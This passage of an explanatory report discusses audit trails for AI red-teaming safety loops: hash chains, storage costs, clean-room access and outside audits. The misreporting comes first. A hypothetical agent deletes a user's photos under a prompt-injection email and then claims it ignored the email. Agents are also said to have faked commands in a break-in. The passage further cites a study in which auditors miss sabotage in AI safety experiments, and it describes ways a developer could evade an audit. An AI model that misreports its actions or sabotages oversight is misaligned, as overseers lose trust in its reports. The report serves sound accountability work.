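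| Judges them | Unclear; a simulator reports what the agent did | Programs and models | Programs and models | WildGuard |
| Designs the fix | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI's staff | Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 | The researchers |
| Approves the fix | OpenAI, with no person named | OpenAI, with no person named | A monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 | The researchers |
| Releases the model | OpenAI | OpenAI | Nobody, as these were research models | The researchers |
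| Known records | Successful attacks | Attacks, grades and held-out sets | Method papers, code, scores and transcripts | Code, prompts and checkpoints |
| Open to outsiders | A post with an example attack | A paper, a post, system cards and sample attacks | The paper, code and benchmarks | Code, public prompts and checkpoints, with conditions on the weights |

In the two OpenAI loops, outsiders can't see the verdicts or find out who accepted the remaining failures. Anthropic keeps a much better record of how its agents designed each fix, but a model approved the code. Anyone can rerun Self-RedTeam, although the new run will produce different attacks. Outsiders have read OpenAI's raw records in bulk only after the July break-in, and OpenAI chose the period they could investigate.

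Even OpenAI's own record of GPT-Red may have gaps. OpenAI describes GPT-Red's practice calls to the defender as "discarded", which may only mean that they are not used further in training. If OpenAI also deletes them, nobody can later count how many drafts GPT-Red needed to break a defender.

Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) point out in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that an attack success rate is specific to one session and that an auditor may be unable to reproduce it. They suggest averaging several runs, but, as in Maria's case, new tests can't replace the missing records of what the company knew at release.

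Records of AI red teaming often leave out the preparation before the first attack. In computer security, a red team and its client prepare by agreeing on rules of engagement, which set out what the team may attack and how. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming, none of which reported this preparation, and they want AI red teams to adopt the practice. There is little reason not to write down the goals of a test, even if critics are right that rules borrowed from ordinary software could hold back a field that is changing so quickly.

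### What an adequate audit trail contains

Most developers already keep logs, which help engineers find out why a program failed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) explains that an audit trail, by contrast, has to let an auditor or regulator reconstruct what a system did and on whose authority, perhaps years later and without full access to the system.

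Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose putting technical events and human decisions in the same dated record. For a safety training loop, that record should contain:

- the exact versions of the attacker, defender and judge, including the judge's instructions and threshold;
- the goals and threat model, including the kinds of attacker they leave out;
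- every attack, the instructions behind it, the number of drafts and everything the defender did in response;
- every verdict, and every override with the reason and the name of the person who made it;
- the examples selected for training and the rule that selected them;
- the held-out results for every checkpoint tested, including those the company didn't release;
- every approval, with a name, a date, the reasons and any conditions.

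The record should include unreleased checkpoints, because the best score out of many is probably partly luck. It should also include rejected training examples. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) describes a system that bars failed outputs from training but keeps them in the record, so a reviewer can check whether the filter worked.

The full text of each attack is also useful to the developer. Practitioners interviewed for *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* wanted to repeat an attack after a fix to see whether the system still failed. For an attack spread over several messages, they would need the whole exchange.

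Ojewale and colleagues add waivers, which companies might prefer to leave out, to the record. A manager who lets a release skip one of the usual checks has to record who allowed it, why, and for how long. But their advice to store summaries instead of full text, which protects customers' privacy, would be a mistake for most safety training loops, because the emails and files in these attacks are usually artificial and nobody can re-score an attack from a summary.

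### One attack from its first draft to the released model

Suppose that Maria's developer had kept such a trail. Ana chose the attacker's goals, Ben the judge, and Carla approved the release. The trail for one of the 10,000 attacks in the first round might look like this:

| Entry | Date | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 5, 2026 | Ana approves a threat model in which the attacker controls the text of one email and wants the agent to delete files |
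| 2 | October 8 | Version 3 of the attacker writes attack 4,817, in which a fake backup service asks the agent to empty a photo folder. Version 7 of the agent empties it, then tells the user that it ignored a suspicious email |
| 3 | October 8 | Version 2 of the judge, which reads only the agent's final message, marks the attack as a failure |
| 4 | October 12 | A reviewer reading a random sample of failures notices the deletion, and Ben changes the verdict to a success |
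| 5 | October 14 | A program adds the attack to the training data, with the response the agent should have given |
| 6 | October 20 | Version 8 of the agent resists the attack and 194 of 200 held-out variants |
| 7 | December 18 | Carla approves version 8, cites the six remaining failures and requires the agent to ask before it deletes more than ten files |
| 8 | January 11, 2027 | The company releases version 8, after checking that its weights are identical to those Carla approved |

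With these entries, Maria's expert could establish that the company knew about this kind of attack three months before the release. The expert could also see that Carla knew of the six failures and tried to limit the damage.

Entry 4 raises the harder question of whether Ben had the attacks from that round re-scored. By October 12 he knew that the judge couldn't see what the agent had done. The judge had marked 9,400 of the attacks as failures, and others among them might also have been successes. If the trail contains no entry for re-scoring them, Ben should explain why, though the missing entry counts against him only if the trail is complete.

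### How linked hashes reveal later changes

Linked hashes make it much harder for the company to edit the trail after Maria complains. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

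Ojewale and colleagues calculate a hash for each entry from its content and the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry n = SHA-256(entry n + hash of entry n − 1)

The first entry uses a fixed word in place of an earlier hash. If a manager removes the six failures from entry 7, an auditor who recalculates the hashes will find that entry 7 no longer matches its stored hash. If the manager also replaces that hash, entry 8 will no longer match, because its hash depends on entry 7's original hash.

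The manager's remaining option is to recalculate every hash from entry 7 onwards, which a program can do in seconds and which would make the chain consistent again. Cutting off the last few entries would also leave the chain consistent. To guard against both, the company has to send the latest hash regularly to somebody it doesn't control, such as a regulator or a public timestamping service. If the company had deposited the hash of entry 8 on the day of the release, the rewritten chain would end in a different hash, which would expose the change. Ojewale and colleagues recommend outside deposits as an option, but their trial software stores only the chain, so it wouldn't detect a complete rewrite.

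For millions of attacks, a Merkle tree is more practical. The developer hashes every attack record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that the public logs of the certificates websites use to prove their identity already work this way. With 10 million records, the developer can prove that a particular attack belongs to the set by revealing only that attack and 24 hashes, which add less than a kilobyte of data.

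### Why a hash can't show that an entry was true

A hash only proves that an entry hasn't changed since the company deposited the hash. The judge's verdict in entry 3 was wrong from the beginning, and the chain would preserve that mistake. If Carla's assistant had entered the approval in her name, the chain would preserve that too. Hashing the transcripts from the July break-in immediately would also have preserved the commands that some agents had faked.

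The chain also can't reveal an attack that nobody recorded. A company could run the loop twice, log only the better run, and still produce a valid set of hashes.

Some measures make omissions easier to catch. A program can number every attack before it starts, so that a missing record leaves a gap. An auditor can compare the number of recorded attacks with the computing time the company paid for. Keeping the log out of the models' reach also helps. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a framework for agents that defend computer networks, sends the evidence through a one-way channel into storage that the agent can't rewrite.

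Kang and colleagues also measure completeness as the share of required records that are available after an incident, and by default they require 95%. They illustrate this with two invented scenarios and haven't tried it in a working security centre. For a safety training loop, a single percentage could be misleading because overrides and approvals make up such a small part of the record that a trail could be 99.9% complete without containing any of them.

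### Whether storage is too expensive

Suppose a loop runs 10 million episodes, each of which takes up 20 kilobytes, or roughly 3,000 words of text. The total is

10,000,000 × 20 kB = 200 GB

which fits on an ordinary laptop. If cloud storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, the company would pay $4 a month, or $480 over ten years.

Agents produce much longer records. At 2 megabytes per episode, records from the same loop would fill 20 terabytes and cost $48,000 to store for ten years. Saving the models takes even more space. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 2 terabytes, so storing 100 checkpoints for ten years would cost about $480,000. That is a large expense for a university, which might save only a few checkpoints, but a minor one for a company that uses as much computing power on safety training as on a production model.

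Reading the record costs far more than storing it. One person working full time would need about 167 years to read all 10 million episodes at two minutes each. A developer can reasonably say that it can't have people review everything, but storage costs are not a reasonable justification for deleting the text.

### Protecting a store of working attacks

A complete trail also contains working attacks, and a thief could use the verdicts to find them. Many might succeed against older models or other companies' products. A developer could remove this danger by keeping only hashes of the attacks, but that would also destroy the evidence, because nobody can recover an attack from its hash.

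*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that "authorised parties" be able to reconstruct what an agent did, including the plans it rejected. Few people are asking for the whole record to be public, so the remaining problem is how to give those parties access to it safely.

Developers could let auditors examine sensitive records in a clean room, a secure environment where they cannot copy material or take it away. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for red-teaming logs, with no outside network and a record of everything the auditor does. General auditors would see only policies and similar documents. The company could also limit how long an auditor has access and how many queries the auditor can make. OpenAI did something similar when it gave the research group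 Apollo limited access to the hidden reasoning of two models. Clean rooms protect the attacks well, but they are slow, and the developer controls the building and the computers.

Sampled review exposes much less. The developer first commits itself to all 10 million records by giving a regulator the top hash of its Merkle tree. The regulator then chooses 300 episodes at random, and the developer can't replace an embarrassing one after learning which were chosen. The reviewers see only 0.003% of the attacks. A sample that small can show that a judge is often wrong, but it will probably miss a rare and serious failure.

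An outside organisation could also re-score the whole record with its own judge. It would run the judge inside the clean room and take out only the totals and the share of verdicts on which the two judges disagreed. If each 20-kilobyte episode is about 5,000 tokens (the units in which companies charge for models), 10 million episodes contain 50 billion tokens. Re-scoring them at $1 per million tokens would cost $50,000. No person would have to read the attacks, but a second judge would also have missed the deleted photographs if it read only the agent's final message.

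It would probably be most useful to have the second judge re-score everything and have people read a random sample, along with some of the cases where the judges disagreed. The public could see the totals and the disagreement rate without learning how to carry out any of the attacks.

### Internal and outside audits

Gomez and colleagues propose that AI companies set up internal audit departments that report to the board, as banks have done for decades. The evidence they say such a department would need includes the raw logs of red-teaming exercises, which auditors would use to check whether a fix addresses the cause of a failure or only the prompts that exposed it. Auditors would also compare the weights of the tested model with those of the released one, as Maria's developer did in entry 8.

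The main objection is that internal auditors work for the company they are auditing. Gomez and colleagues suggest bringing in outside specialists under an internal head of audit, which helps with expertise but only partly with independence. They also warn that audits of a model's behaviour go out of date quickly and delay releases more than other kinds of audit. In a sample audit finding, they describe a company that deleted conversation data before anyone could investigate an incident, and they give 90 days as an example of how long to keep flagged sessions. That is much too short for a safety training loop, because the developer would have deleted attack 4,817 before Maria received her email.

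Outside auditors would have more independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second, recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access to private information and covers the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues concede that the two highest levels aren't yet feasible.

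They also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. This would matter a lot for a loop that produces a new checkpoint every few days. For example, an auditor might approve the process and the judge for six months and let automatic tests cover each checkpoint. A new audit would be needed if the developer changed the judge.

### Proof of how a model was trained

An auditor who has the saved attacks still can't be sure that the developer trained the model on them. Several groups are working on records that would prove that it did. In one method, called proof of learning, the developer saves checkpoints and data during training to show that a particular process produced a particular model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this method as still needing research and development.

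Chips could also produce the evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would issue signed certificates stating facts about a training run, such as how much computing it used. More detailed certificates might cover the training data. For a safety training loop, the ideal certificate would confirm that training used exactly the attacks in the audit trail. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says such records might show whether a developer used reinforcement learning or trained a model to follow a particular set of principles. It also says that how to check this without exposing the developer's secrets is an open problem.

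Developers could adopt simpler tools now, without waiting for new chips. The training platform in *AIBoMGen* (2026) automatically produces a signed list of each training job's components. *AuditWeave* (2026) tests a hash-linked record of AI-assisted work for speed and tamper detection. However, tools like these can't show that the judge was any good.

### Whether auditors can find problems in a full record

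All these proposals assume that a competent auditor with a good record will notice what went wrong. The best test of that assumption so far is discouraging. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which one researcher carried out ten new AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions meant to reach the wrong conclusion. The 25 human auditors received the code, the results, the final report and a log of file changes and commands. They had 90 minutes for each case and could run their own experiments and use AI assistants.

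The auditors did little better than chance at telling sabotaged experiments from honest ones. When Shenoy and colleagues compared a random audit of a sabotaged experiment with a random audit of an honest one, the sabotaged experiment had the higher suspicion score 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On average, an auditor fully identified only 17% of the sabotage. For 16 of the 33 acts of sabotage, every auditor who could have found the act missed it.

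False alarms would make matters worse. If only 1% of real experiments were sabotaged and auditors flagged every case they considered at least 50% likely to be sabotage, about 1.6% of their flags would be correct. A company would have to investigate around 60 flagged experiments to find one case of sabotage.

AI auditors may do better. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the sabotage without running any experiments, though the study is too small to establish that it beats people. Pooling audits also helped. With half credit for partial answers, the average human score rose from 21.9% to 47.0% when Shenoy and colleagues combined the three to six audits of each experiment. In practice, someone would still have to separate the correct findings from the wrong ones.

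The results may not apply directly to safety training loops. One person devised all the sabotage, and the log left out their conversations with coding assistants, which might have revealed some of it. A routine audit would also look for honest mistakes, which nobody has tried to hide.

But the experiment exposes a weakness that better logging wouldn't remove. In one case, the saboteur made the effect under study look weaker by training a model on 10,000 examples instead of the 20,000 used in the honest version, and the log recorded this accurately. A developer could similarly make its model look safe by giving the attacker too few queries, while still keeping an accurate log. Auditors would be more likely to catch this if researchers had to justify such choices before seeing any results, as Anthropic's agents do in their method papers. The saboteur would then have had to explain why 10,000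 examples were enough, and an auditor could have tested that explanation by training on 20,000.
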